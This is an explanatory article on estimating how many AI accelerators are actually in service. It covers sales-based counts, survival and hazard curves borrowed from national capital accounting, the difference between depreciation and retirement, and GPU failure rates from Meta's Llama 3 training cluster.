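# Retirement, failure and survival curves in estimates of the installed stock of AI chips

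## From chips sold to chips in service

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model to fit large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel, and an accelerator does vast numbers of them at once. The best known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for computer graphics. Successive generations include the A100 (2020), the H100 and other "Hopper" chips (from 2022), and "Blackwell" chips such as the B200 (from late 2024). Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one named Trainium. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and an H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, according to *What you need to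 know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI.

People estimate how many AI accelerators exist because the supply limits what anyone can do with AI. A developer with more chips can train larger models or serve more users, and chips were hard to get in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and argued that the scarcity gives the United States more reason to care where each chip goes. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. To judge whether these restrictions work, one needs to know roughly how much hardware China and everyone else have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years at just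 over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

### Why the count starts with sales

No public census of working accelerators exists, and owners seldom disclose how many they run. Sales are easier to track because a handful of designers supply most of the world's accelerators, and several of them report revenue every quarter. Analysts can estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue.

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. It divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get the number of units. It estimates the number of Google's TPUs less directly, from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production. For Huawei's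 chips, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one good check on the method in late 2025, when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. That is a respectable match for an estimate built from revenue and press reports of prices, though the Blackwell figure is some 15 percent too low. Other designers disclose less. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public dataset of these estimates, the upper bound of most 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the lower bound. Any correction for retired chips adds to that uncertainty.

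### Flows, stocks and cohorts

The number of chips that Nvidia sells in one quarter is a flow, a quantity per period of time. A stock is a quantity at a date. Adding up all the flows up to a given date gives cumulative sales. The installed stock is smaller because it includes only the chips still in service, or available for service, on that date.

A cohort is the set of chips that entered service in the same period. Estimators rarely know when a chip entered service, so they usually use the date of sale instead. For example, Epoch AI's central estimate for the A100s that Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2022 is 147,645 units, with a range from about 113,000 to 191,000. The estimate excludes most of January because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on January 31. Keeping cohorts separate matters because a four-year-old chip is more likely to have left service than a new one. National accountants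 face the same problem with trucks and machine tools. They use a survival function, which gives the share of a cohort still in service at each age.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the capacity newly installed that year was 2.7 times the previous year's. When a stock triples in a year, two thirds of the year-end total was added that year. Most of the capacity bought by the end of 2025 was therefore less than twelve months old, which leaves comparatively little old hardware to subtract for retirement and failure.

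### The scale of cumulative sales

Counting chips gives an A100 the same weight as a B200, although the newer B200 does several times as much work. Estimators therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI uses operations on 8-bit numbers, a format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The 147,645 A100s of early 2022 come to 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third each.

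H100-equivalents are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. On an Epoch AI index that accounts for these factors, the world's capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Old chips probably count for even less on that index than their H100-equivalents suggest.

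Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia made about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents as well. These figures are based on sales and do not subtract chips that have since left service.

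The numbers for 2026 are much larger. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. If total sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 2026 will add more than 30 million H100-equivalents, more than all earlier years together. A pause between chip generations could make this extrapolation inaccurate.

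Readers easily mistake such a total for an installed stock. In July 2026 a *New York Times* article, excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, cited Epoch AI for "about 20 million A.I. chips crammed into the data centers", but Epoch AI counts chips delivered, wherever they went afterwards. Epoch AI makes the same slip in its overview, which describes Nvidia's 66 percent as a share of the capacity "in use".

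### Sold but not yet running

Cumulative sales can overstate the installed stock even when no chips have been retired, because a delivered chip needs a building, cooling and a power connection before it can run. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says that its figures for AMD, an American chip designer, reflect chips produced and sold, which customers may bring online later.

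Sources disagree about how long after sale chips enter service. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, a newsletter article hostile to the AI industry's accounts of itself, argues that most recent purchases are sitting in storage. The main example is Microsoft. Working with *The Guardian* and a source familiar with the company's capacity, Zitron found about 2.2 million chips drawing some 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data center capacity centered on AI chips. The agreement on power makes the count of installed chips credible, but it does not establish the backlog of chips bought but not installed. At the time of the investigation, Zitron also could not tell whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI.

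Even a short delay between sale and first use would matter at current growth rates. If every chip waited three months and cumulative capacity tripled each year at a steady pace, about 24 percent of all capacity ever sold would be waiting at any given moment. An estimator who groups these chips with retired ones will misjudge both, because only the waiting chips will enter the stock later.

### Failure, retirement and depreciation

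An AI chip can fail, be retired or lose value, and any of these can happen without the others. Much of the confusion about how long AI chips last comes from using evidence about one of these events to answer a question about another.

A failure is a fault that stops a chip or the job running on it. For example, a GPU might crash during a training run. An operator restarts the machine, the GPU passes its tests, and the job resumes from its last saved state. The engineers log a failure, but the owner still has the same number of chips, and the GPU would sell for as much as the one next to it.

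A chip is retired when it leaves the stock for good. Some chips are retired because they have a fault that nobody can repair, but owners also retire chips that still work. Suppose a data center full of A100s already uses all the electricity its grid connection can supply. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt, so replacing the A100s with B200s can triple the site's output without a new power line. The A100s are retired if the owner sends them to a recycler, even though they still work. If the owner instead sells them to someone who uses them elsewhere, they leave the company's fleet but stay in the world's stock.

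Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value as it ages. Suppose a company buys a GPU for $25,000, about the average price implied by Huang's figures for the Hopper generation, and spreads the cost evenly over five years. It records an expense of $5,000 a year, and after five years the chip's book value is zero, though the chip may still be in service. The five years are the chip's accounting useful life, which the company chooses under accounting rules. Its service life, the time from entering service to retirement, can be longer or shorter. Its resale price also falls as better chips arrive, independently of the accounting schedule.

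An estimator who counts every logged failure as a lost chip will subtract far too many, because restarts and repairs return many chips to work. Using the accounting life as a retirement date can remove chips that are still earning money in year six, or keep chips that their owner scrapped in year four to make room for better ones.

### What retirement does to each count

A stock of chips can be counted in units, computing capacity, electric power or money, and these counts diverge as the technology changes. OpenAI's reported power capacity rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a bit more than ninefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about 17-fold over the same two years. Computing capacity grew faster than power because each new generation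 of chips does more computing per watt.

For the same reason, retiring a group of chips lowers the unit count and total computing capacity by different percentages. If owners had scrapped all of those 147,645 A100s from early 2022 by the end of 2025, the unit count would fall by about 0.7 percent of the 20 million chips sold, while computing capacity would fall by only about 0.2 percent.

Their share of power falls in between. At 400 watts each, the rating of the common server version, these A100s could draw 59 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated a total of more than 10 gigawatts for all the chips in its data at the start of 2026, and 59 megawatts is just under 0.6 percent of 10 gigawatts. That total covers only the chips. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, less than half of the power consumed in an AI data center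 reaches the chips, and the rest goes to cooling and other equipment. Measuring the power used by whole buildings might not reveal the retirement at all, because an owner short of electricity will use the freed 59 megawatts for new chips.

How much the scrapped cohort reduces the total in dollars depends on whether the estimator uses purchase or resale prices. Epoch AI assumes that A100s cost between $10,000 and $15,000 apiece in 2022 and 2023, so at purchase prices it would reduce the total by about $1.5 to $2.2 billion. At resale prices the reduction would be much smaller, because the chips had already lost much of their value while they were still running.

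A single old cohort makes little difference to any of the four counts, but it predates the surge in sales, and the much larger cohorts that followed are getting older. What must an estimator subtract from cumulative sales to get the number of chips in service, and how much does the subtraction matter?

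## How national accountants subtract old assets

Government statisticians know roughly what firms buy each year, but seldom how much of it is left. Most of them use the perpetual-inventory method: they add up past purchases, after cutting each year's purchases down to the share they expect to have survived. The standard guide is the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote for statistical offices. The core of the method fits on one line:

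stock at t = sum over ages a of purchases(t − a) × survival(a)

Here purchases(t − a) is what owners bought a years before date t, and survival(a) is the share of a cohort still in service at age a. Suppose a company bought 100 accelerators in one year, 200 in the next, then 400, then 800. At the end of the fourth year the sum looks like this:

| Cohort | Chips bought | Share surviving | Chips in service |
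|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Year 3 | 400 | 97% | 388 |
| Year 4 | 800 | 100% | 800 |
| Total | 1,500 | | 1,438 |

The company still has 1,438 of its 1,500 chips, or just under 96 percent, even though it has lost almost a third of its oldest cohort. The survival rates in this example are invented, and the main difficulty in practice is finding real ones.

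### Putting purchases into comparable units

A country's machines are too varied to count one by one, so statisticians work with spending, and this adds a step. Before they apply any survival rates, they convert every year's spending into the prices of a single year. The OECD works through an example with 16 years of purchases of one class of asset. Firms spent 900 in year 8, when the price index for new assets of this kind stood at 1.149. By year 16 the index had risen to 1.346, so the same assets would cost about 1,054 new. About 84 percent of assets survive to age eight, which leaves about 887 of the 1,054 in the stock. Some of the other years show how the weights fall with age:

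| Year of purchase | Spending at the time | In prices of year 16 | Share surviving | Surviving stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 672.9 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 700 | 853.3 | 50.0% | 426.4 |
| 8 | 900 | 1,054.5 | 84.1% | 886.9 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,298.9 | 99.8% | 1,296.9 |
| 16 | 800 | 800.0 | 100% | 800.0 |
| All 16 years | 14,050 | 16,152.5 | | 11,173.6 |

The surviving stock is 69 percent of everything the firms bought. The survival rates in the OECD's table do not match the text around them. The text gives the average service life as eight years, but half the assets in the table are still in service at age ten, and the column fits a normal curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two. The text also assigns the 0.6 percent survival rate to age 16, but that cohort is 15 years old in the table.

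The price index has to allow for quality as well as inflation. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, a constant-quality index falls by half, and a dollar spent on computers last year counts as 50 cents at this year's prices. H100-equivalents make the same quality adjustment for accelerators, while a simple count of chips doesn't need one. Good constant-quality indexes are scarce. In *Measuring capital in the Netherlands* (2009), van den Bergen, de Haan and colleagues explain that Statistics Netherlands used American price statistics for computers because its own did not adjust adequately for quality.

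The accelerator example gave the newest cohort full weight, as if all 800 chips had arrived on the last day of December. The OECD assumes that purchases are spread evenly over the year, so the newest cohort is on average half a year old at year-end, the one before it a year and a half, and so on. When sales rise steeply within the year, the average chip is even younger. Quarterly cohorts, such as those in Epoch AI's sales data, remove most of this timing problem.

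### Retirement, survival and hazard

There are three ways to describe how a cohort shrinks. The retirement distribution, f(a), gives the share of the original cohort that leaves service at age a. The survival function, S(a), gives the share that remains. The hazard rate, h(a), gives the share of the chips still in service at the start of a year that leave during that year. With age in whole years, and S(0) equal to 1, three equations connect them:

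f(a) = S(a − 1) − S(a)

h(a) = f(a) / S(a − 1)

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

An estimator who has any one of the three can therefore work out the other two. In the accelerator example, survival falls from 100 percent to 97, 90 and then 70 percent. The cohort loses 3 percent of its original chips in the first year, 7 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. The hazards are 3, 7.2 and 22.2 percent. They are higher than the losses after the first year because they are measured against the chips that remain at the start of each year, not the original cohort. Multiplying the yearly survival rates (0.97 × 0.928 × 0.778) gives the final survival of 70 percent.

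The retirement share and the hazard are nearly equal for young cohorts, so confusing them does little harm, but they diverge for old cohorts. In the OECD example, 19 percent of the original assets retire between ages nine and ten, and fewer than 2 percent retire between ages 14 and 15, because hardly any are left by then. The hazard rises from 28 percent in the first interval to 73 percent in the second.

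Evidence about real equipment often comes as a hazard rate, the share of machines in use at the start of a period that are retired during it. A data center operator knows how many machines it had in January and how many of them it scrapped by December, but may no longer know how many it bought five years ago.

### The shapes of retirement curves

Few owners have records long enough to give a survival rate for every age, so statisticians usually pick a mathematical curve and fit it to the available data. The simplest curve, simultaneous exit, assumes that every asset in a cohort retires at the average service life, T, so S(a) is 1 before T and 0 afterwards. The OECD calls this pattern inappropriate because some assets break early and others run for years past the average.

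A linear curve spreads retirements evenly from installation until twice the average life T, so S(a) = 1 − a/(2T). The OECD rejects it as well, because owners rarely discard equipment they have just installed. A delayed linear curve confines retirements to a window around the average, for example from 80 to 120 percent of T. This is more realistic, but retirements still start and stop abruptly.

With a constant hazard, a chip that survives to its sixth year is as likely to leave service that year as it was in its first. Survival falls exponentially, S(a) = e^(−λa), and the average life is 1/λ. In yearly steps this becomes S(a) = (1 − h)^a, where h is the probability that a surviving chip leaves service in a given year. The assumption suits random losses, such as damage from a burst pipe, but it fits planned replacement poorly, because an owner who means to replace chips after five years does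 not scrap a fifth of them in the first.

Most statistical offices that model retirement separately prefer bell-shaped distributions, in which retirements build up slowly, peak near the average life and tail off. The normal distribution, which Epoch AI also assumes for AI chips, has the density

f(a) = e^(−(a − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))

where m is the average life and s the standard deviation. It is symmetric, and about 95 percent of retirements fall within two standard deviations of the mean. Its weakness is that it runs on below age zero. If s is half of m, the formula retires about 2 percent of the cohort before anyone has bought it. With s at a quarter of m the problem all but vanishes.

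The lognormal distribution avoids this by applying the normal curve to the logarithm of age:

f(a) = e^(−(ln a − μ)² / 2σ²) / (aσ√(2π)), with σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

The lognormal distribution allows almost no retirements in the first year and has a long right tail, which the user has to cut off somewhere. According to the OECD, statisticians in the European Union have used it with a standard deviation between a quarter and half of the average life, and the French statistical office, INSEE, found that it reproduces observed discards well.

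The Weibull distribution, which Statistics Netherlands uses, is the most flexible of the common choices:

S(a) = e^(−(λa)^α) and h(a) = αλ(λa)^(α − 1)

The scale parameter λ stretches or squeezes the curve along the age axis, and the shape parameter α controls how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls if α is below 1, as it would if defective units dropped out early and left the sound ones behind. It is constant if α is 1. It rises at a slowing rate if α is between 1 and 2, in a straight line if α is 2, and at an increasing rate if α is above 2. The average life is Γ(1 + 1/α)/λ, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

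Germany's statistical office models retirement ages with a gamma distribution, because that shape matches the ages at which cars are deregistered. For most goods it sets both parameters to 9. The density is then 9⁹x⁸e^(−9x)/8!, where x is age divided by the average life.

Winfrey curves are older than most of these applications. In the 1920s and 1930s Robley Winfrey, a research engineer in Iowa, gathered retirement records for 176 groups of assets, among them waterworks boilers, railway sleepers and more than 6,000 Model T Fords. He sorted the patterns into 18 typical curves: some symmetric, others with their peak to the left or right of the average. Several countries still use them. For the symmetric curves, the percentage of the cohort that retires in each tenth of the average life is

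F₀ × (1 − x²/100)^m

where x is the distance from the average life, in tenths of that life. The curve that Winfrey labelled S2 has F₀ = 11.911 and m = 3.70. The more peaked S3 has F₀ = 15.610 and m = 6.902. (The OECD describes x as the asset's age, but its own worked figures come out only if x is the distance from the mean.) Both curves end at exactly twice the average life.

The following table shows how much these choices matter. It gives the percentage of a cohort still in service under several of them, using an illustrative average life of six years. The normal and lognormal curves have a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

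| Retirement curve | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous exit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Linear | 83 | 67 | 33 |
| Constant hazard | 72 | 51 | 26 |
| Weibull, α = 2 | 92 | 71 | 25 |
| Gamma, German parameters | 100 | 85 | 16 |
| Winfrey S2 | 99 | 85 | 15 |
| Normal | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| Lognormal | 100 | 94 | 10 |

Two people who agree that chips last six years on average can therefore disagree about whether half of a four-year-old cohort is gone or none of it. Most of the world's accelerators are less than four years old, so estimates of the stock depend mainly on the early part of the curve, which the average life alone does not determine. A combination of curves may be more realistic than any single row of the table. If random faults and planned replacement are independent, their survival functions multiply. Adding a random loss of 2 percent a year to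 the normal curve in the table would lower survival at four years from 91 percent to about 84 percent.

### What discard surveys have found

Every one of these curves needs an average service life, and Blades (1983), in *Service Lives of Fixed Assets*, counted estimating it among the harder problems of the method. The OECD's list of sources includes tax schedules, company accounts, surveys, official registers and expert advice. German statisticians start from the tax authorities' tables and lengthen the lives by 20 to 100 percent, because tax rules set cautiously short lives. The statisticians give data-processing equipment an average of five years. Many offices also look at what other countries assume, which can create an apparent consensus that nobody has investigated.

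Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2023) say in *Sensitivity of capital and MFP measurement to asset depreciation patterns* that the evidence is still thin. They also found that applying other G7 countries' depreciation rates to American data could shrink the US net capital stock by up to a third.

In a 1978 French study, which the OECD summarizes, Atkinson and Mairesse estimated equipment lives without retirement records. They had the yearly equipment purchases of 124 manufacturing firms and the total equipment on the firms' books. They searched for the retirement curve that made accumulated purchases, minus retirements, match the book totals, and arrived at average lives of 16 to 21 years. The same method would work for any cloud company that published both its chip purchases and the size of its fleet.

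Direct surveys of discards are rare, and the Dutch one is among the best documented. Until 2003, Statistics Netherlands sent enumerators to manufacturing firms with at least 100 employees to record the equipment in use, covering each industry about once every five years. It also sent the same group of firms a yearly questionnaire about what they had discarded. Van den Bergen and colleagues matched the two sources firm by firm. For each cohort, they divided the stock left after the year's discards by the stock at the start of the year to get the survival rate for that year of age, which is one minus the hazard. They multiplied the yearly rates together to get a survival function and fitted a Weibull curve to it.

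The average lives they adopted for computers range from five years among makers of cars and other transport equipment to 14 years in textiles and leather. The shape of the survival curve also differs between industries. Computers at paper manufacturers have an average life of six years and a shape parameter of 1.32, so their hazard rises only slowly with age, and the fitted curve leaves about 60 percent in service after four years. At petroleum refiners, the average life is eight years and the shape parameter is 2.84, and about 91 percent are still in service after four years. Erumban's *Lifetimes of machinery and equipment* (2008), which also links Dutch stock and discard surveys, puts the average life in manufacturing at nine years for computers, six for transport equipment and 26 for machinery.

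The Dutch method is a better guide for chip estimators than the exact Dutch figures. Van den Bergen and colleagues suspect that firms left some discards off the questionnaire, which would make service lives look too long. Where the data for an industry were poor, they borrowed a curve from a related industry, and four industries share identical parameters for computers. The surveys also date from the 1990s and early 2000s, when a factory might keep a slow computer for a decade because it still ran the one program it needed. In a data center that is short of power, an accelerator competes with newer models for that power as soon as they go on sale.

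Resale is another difficulty, and it applies directly to chips. The Dutch statisticians counted a computer as discarded when a firm sold it second-hand, because they assumed the buyer was a household or in another industry. Their figures therefore measure how long computers stay in one industry, which may be much shorter than how long they run.

Japan's survey of asset disposals distinguishes assets that companies discarded from those they sold for further use. *Measurement of Depreciation Rates Based on Disposal Asset Data in Japan* (Nomura and Momose, 2008) describes 260,262 disposals that companies reported in two survey rounds, with the months of purchase and disposal for each. Companies had discarded 216,839 of these assets and sold 37,915. To estimate service lives, Nomura and Momose used only assets that companies had bought new and later discarded, about 70 percent of the total.

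Nomura and Momose warn that mixing sales with discards may bias estimates of service lives upward, while the OECD expects it to make them too short. For accelerators, an underestimate seems more likely. If a cloud company sells a GPU at age four and the buyer runs it until age seven, a survey that treats the sale as a discard records a service life of four years.

In a fast-growing fleet, disposal records alone can make chips seem shorter-lived than they are, even if every disposal is a genuine retirement. In the accelerator example, the company has retired 62 chips: 21 at age one, 21 at age two and 20 at age three, for an average of about two years. An analyst who saw only these records might conclude that accelerators last two years, although 70 percent of the oldest cohort is still running at age three. The retired chips are young because nearly all the company's chips are young. The Dutch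 calculation avoids this error by dividing each year's discards by the stock in use at the start of the year.

### Gross, productive and net stock

Once they have a survival function, national accountants can calculate three stocks from the same purchases. The gross stock values every surviving asset at the price of a new one. The 11,173.6 in the worked example is a gross stock. The productive stock also allows for wear, so a ten-year-old lorry that spends a month of every year in the workshop counts for less than a new one. The net stock, or wealth stock, is what the surviving assets are worth on the market, given the years of service they have left.

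For the same 16 years of purchases, the OECD calculates a productive stock of 5,501.6 and a net stock of 4,111.9, assuming that each asset's efficiency declines in a straight line to zero over its life. The three stocks are all correct but measure different things, and they equal 69, 34 and 25 percent of everything the firms bought.

A count of chips in service most resembles the gross stock, since each chip counts in full until retirement. Converting the count into H100-equivalents does not change this, because an A100 counts for as much in its fifth year as in its first.

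How chips age determines whether the count also measures productive capacity. The OECD accepts the gross stock as a guide to capacity only where assets keep their full efficiency until they stop working, a pattern economists call "one-hoss-shay". Van den Bergen and colleagues assume this pattern for computers, though they had no Dutch data on it, and a gradual decline for machinery. Assuming full efficiency seems fair for accelerators too, since a working GPU does not slow down much with age, but the assumption would not hold for a chip that spends more and more time under repair.

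The match is looser when a total mixes several kinds of asset. Accountants add up gross stocks at the prices of new assets, but they weight each kind of productive stock by its user cost. This is roughly what the owner would have to charge to rent the asset out for a year, including financing and the expected loss in value. H100-equivalents weight chips by peak operations per second, which may not be proportional to either price or user cost.

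The net stock corresponds to the resale value of a fleet of chips, which can fall sharply even if the number of chips stays the same.

### Why a depreciation rate does not give a chip count

Many official capital statistics never calculate a gross stock at all. They use a geometric profile, in which a cohort loses a fixed fraction δ of its remaining value every year. This is the usual approach of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), whose formula Pionnier and colleagues reproduce:

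K(t) = K(t − 1) × (1 − δ) + I(t) × (1 − δ/2)

K is the net stock at the end of the year and I is the year's investment, which loses only half a year's depreciation because it arrives, on average, in the middle of the year. The method is convenient because the statistician needs only last year's stock and this year's purchases, not the age of each asset. It also has some theoretical support. Even if each machine loses efficiency in a straight line, the machines in a cohort retire at different ages, so their combined efficiency follows a convex curve that a geometric one approximates well. The BEA makes exceptions for some assets, including computers.

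The rate δ combines two kinds of loss. Some assets in the cohort are gone, and those that remain are worth less. With δ at 20 percent, a cohort keeps 51.2 percent of its value after three years. That could mean that every chip survives at 51.2 percent of its original price, that 80 percent survive at 64 percent of the price, or that 51.2 percent survive at full price. The net stock is the same in all three cases, so the number of surviving chips can't be calculated from δ alone. This is why the OECD lists the gross stock as "not defined" for a geometric profile.

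In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) table that the OECD reprints, office, computing and accounting machinery bought since 1978 has a service life of seven years and depreciates by 31 percent a year. At that rate, a cohort has 22 percent of its value left after four years. Someone who misread the 31 percent as a retirement rate would conclude that 78 percent of the machines had been retired by then, and that the average machine lasted a little over three years, less than half the seven-year service life.

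An estimator may still choose a constant retirement hazard h, as in the table of curves above. The formula (1 − h)^a then gives a proper survival function and gross stock. But h has to come from evidence about chips leaving service, not from resale prices or company accounts.

### Setting the opening stock

The method needs purchase data going back to the oldest asset still in use. That can be more than a century for buildings, but it is only a few years for accelerators. Even so, a series that begins in 2022 misses the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021, and all earlier generations.

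One remedy is to start from a date when somebody counted the stock directly. Statistics Netherlands begins its calculation in 1952, with an inventory of the capital still in operation after the Second World War. Japan carried out a National Wealth Survey twelve times between 1905 and 1970, and Nomura and Momose report that the last one was still the starting point for its national accounts in 2008. A direct count includes only surviving assets, so statisticians need no survival curve for the years before it. They do need the assets' ages to work out how quickly the assets will retire afterwards, and the Dutch had to assume those ages. The 2.2 million chips that Zitron found at Microsoft could serve as such a benchmark for one company, if someone could establish how old they are.

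Without a count, statisticians often assume that purchases had been growing at a steady rate θ before the data begin. If a constant fraction δ of the stock disappears each year, the stock at the start of the first recorded year is

I(−1) × [1 + (1 − δ)/(1 + θ) + ((1 − δ)/(1 + θ))² + …]

where I(−1) is the purchases of the year before. The series in brackets adds up to (1 + θ)/(δ + θ). Since I(−1) × (1 + θ) equals the first recorded year's purchases, I(0), the opening stock is simply I(0)/(δ + θ). Where δ is a depreciation rate, the result is a net stock. Where it is a retirement hazard, the result is a count of surviving units.

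Suppose the company that bought 100 chips in its first recorded year had also been buying before then, and retires 10 percent of its older chips annually. If its purchases had been doubling each year, it started with 100/(0.1 + 1), or about 91 chips. If they had been growing by only 50 percent a year, it started with 100/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 167. Assuming the slower growth nearly doubles the estimated opening stock. But four years later, only about 50 of the 76 extra chips would still be running, compared with 1,438 survivors from later purchases. They would matter even less in H100-equivalents, because they are the oldest and weakest models.

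Pionnier and colleagues tested the steady-growth assumption on long American investment series and found the results unreliable. They recommend that statistical offices extend purchase data as far back as possible before relying on such an assumption. People estimating the stock of AI chips can follow that advice, since Nvidia published quarterly revenue long before 2022.

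## Failure rates reported from large GPU clusters

Few chip owners publish the retirement hazard needed to subtract retired chips from cumulative sales, but several publish how often their chips fail. Most of these figures come from clusters that train large models, where one faulty GPU can halt thousands of others, so engineers log every stoppage and look for its cause.

Reported rates range from less than one to more than a thousand events per hundred chips per year. Operators count very different things as failures, and differences in hardware explain little of the spread. A rate is therefore hard to use without knowing which chips it covers, over what period, and what was counted as a failure.

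### Mean time between failures and the annualized rate

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 chips for six months and logs 25 failures. The chips have accumulated 500 chip-years of operation, so the MTBF is 500/25, or 20 years per chip. The annualized failure rate is the same fraction turned upside down: 25 failures in 500 chip-years, or 5 percent a year. For N chips that run for T years and fail F times,

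MTBF = N × T / F

annualized failure rate = F / (N × T) = 1 / MTBF

If the MTBF is in hours, the annualized rate is 8,766 divided by the MTBF, because an average year has 8,766 hours. Some engineers call this quantity "mean time to failure".

An annualized failure rate can exceed 100 percent because a chip can fail, return to service and fail again, so it differs from the probability that a chip fails at least once during the year. If failures occur at random at a constant rate r, that probability is 1 − e^(−r). At a rate of 11 percent the probability is 10.4 percent, which is nearly the same. One of the clusters below had a rate of 237 percent per server, which implies a 91 percent chance that a given server fails at least once in a year.

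The MTBF describes the hazard at the ages observed, and the operator in the example observed its chips for only six months, so the figure is not a life expectancy either. If one of 1,000 thirty-year-olds dies within a year, the "mean time between deaths" is 1,000 person-years per death, although nobody in the group will live to 1,000.

### The Llama 3 training run

The most quoted failure data come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training a 405-billion-parameter language model on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped 466 times during one 54-day period. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades and similar jobs, and the paper sorts the other 419 by cause.

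The exposure is 16,384 × 54 / 365.25, or about 2,422 GPU-years. Dividing each count by that number gives the annualized rates:

| Cause of interruption | Count | Per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 3.0 |
| Memory on the processor itself (SRAM) | 19 | 0.8 |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 0.7 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 0.2 |
| Thermal interface and sensor | 6 | 0.2 |
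| All GPU causes | 268 | 11.1 |
| Everything else (software, network, other server parts) | 151 | 6.2 |
| Total | 419 | 17.3 |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. Silent data corruption means that a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error.

People quote three "GPU failure rates" from this table. Counting all GPU causes gives 11 percent a year, or an MTBF of nine years. The widely quoted 9 percent counts only the two largest rows (148 + 72 = 220 interruptions), which gives an MTBF of 11 years. Counting only faulty GPUs gives 6 percent and 16 years. The 11 percent rate is the best of the three for a whole accelerator, because bad memory makes a GPU as unusable as a bad processor does.

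A count of 268 has a margin of error of about 12 percent either way from chance alone, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 10 to a little over 12 percent. The GPUs also spent some of the 54 days restarting, but Meta reports more than 90 percent effective training time, so counting only productive hours would raise the rate by a ninth at most.

The paper lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but the correct share is 35.3 percent. The count is probably right, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95. The paper also attributes 58.7 percent of unexpected interruptions to GPU issues, which is the sum of the printed percentages for those issues, but the counts give 64 percent. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related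 interruptions* repeated the 30.1 percent figure.

The frequency of the stops has also been reported inaccurately. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Unexpected interruptions occurred every 3.1 hours, and those caused by GPUs every 4.8 hours.

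Meta's staff had to intervene significantly in only three of the stops, and automation handled the rest. The 11 percent is therefore a rate of interruptions, and anyone who uses it to estimate a chip's lifespan assumes that every interruption permanently disabled a GPU.

### Hours for the cluster, years for the chip

A GPU fault every 4.8 hours may seem to contradict an MTBF of nine years. The two figures agree because failure rates add up across chips. If each of N chips fails at rate r, the group as a whole fails at rate N × r, and

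MTBF of the cluster = MTBF of one chip / N

Nine years is about 79,000 hours, which divided by 16,384 GPUs is 4.8 hours. Even if each of the 268 GPU-related interruptions had involved a different GPU, more than 98 percent of the GPUs would have run for the 54 days without causing one.

The same rule applies to any part that a cluster contains in large numbers. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each network link runs for five years on average before it fails, a job on 100,000 GPUs will probably have its first link failure in less than half an hour. With one link per GPU, the formula gives 26 minutes.

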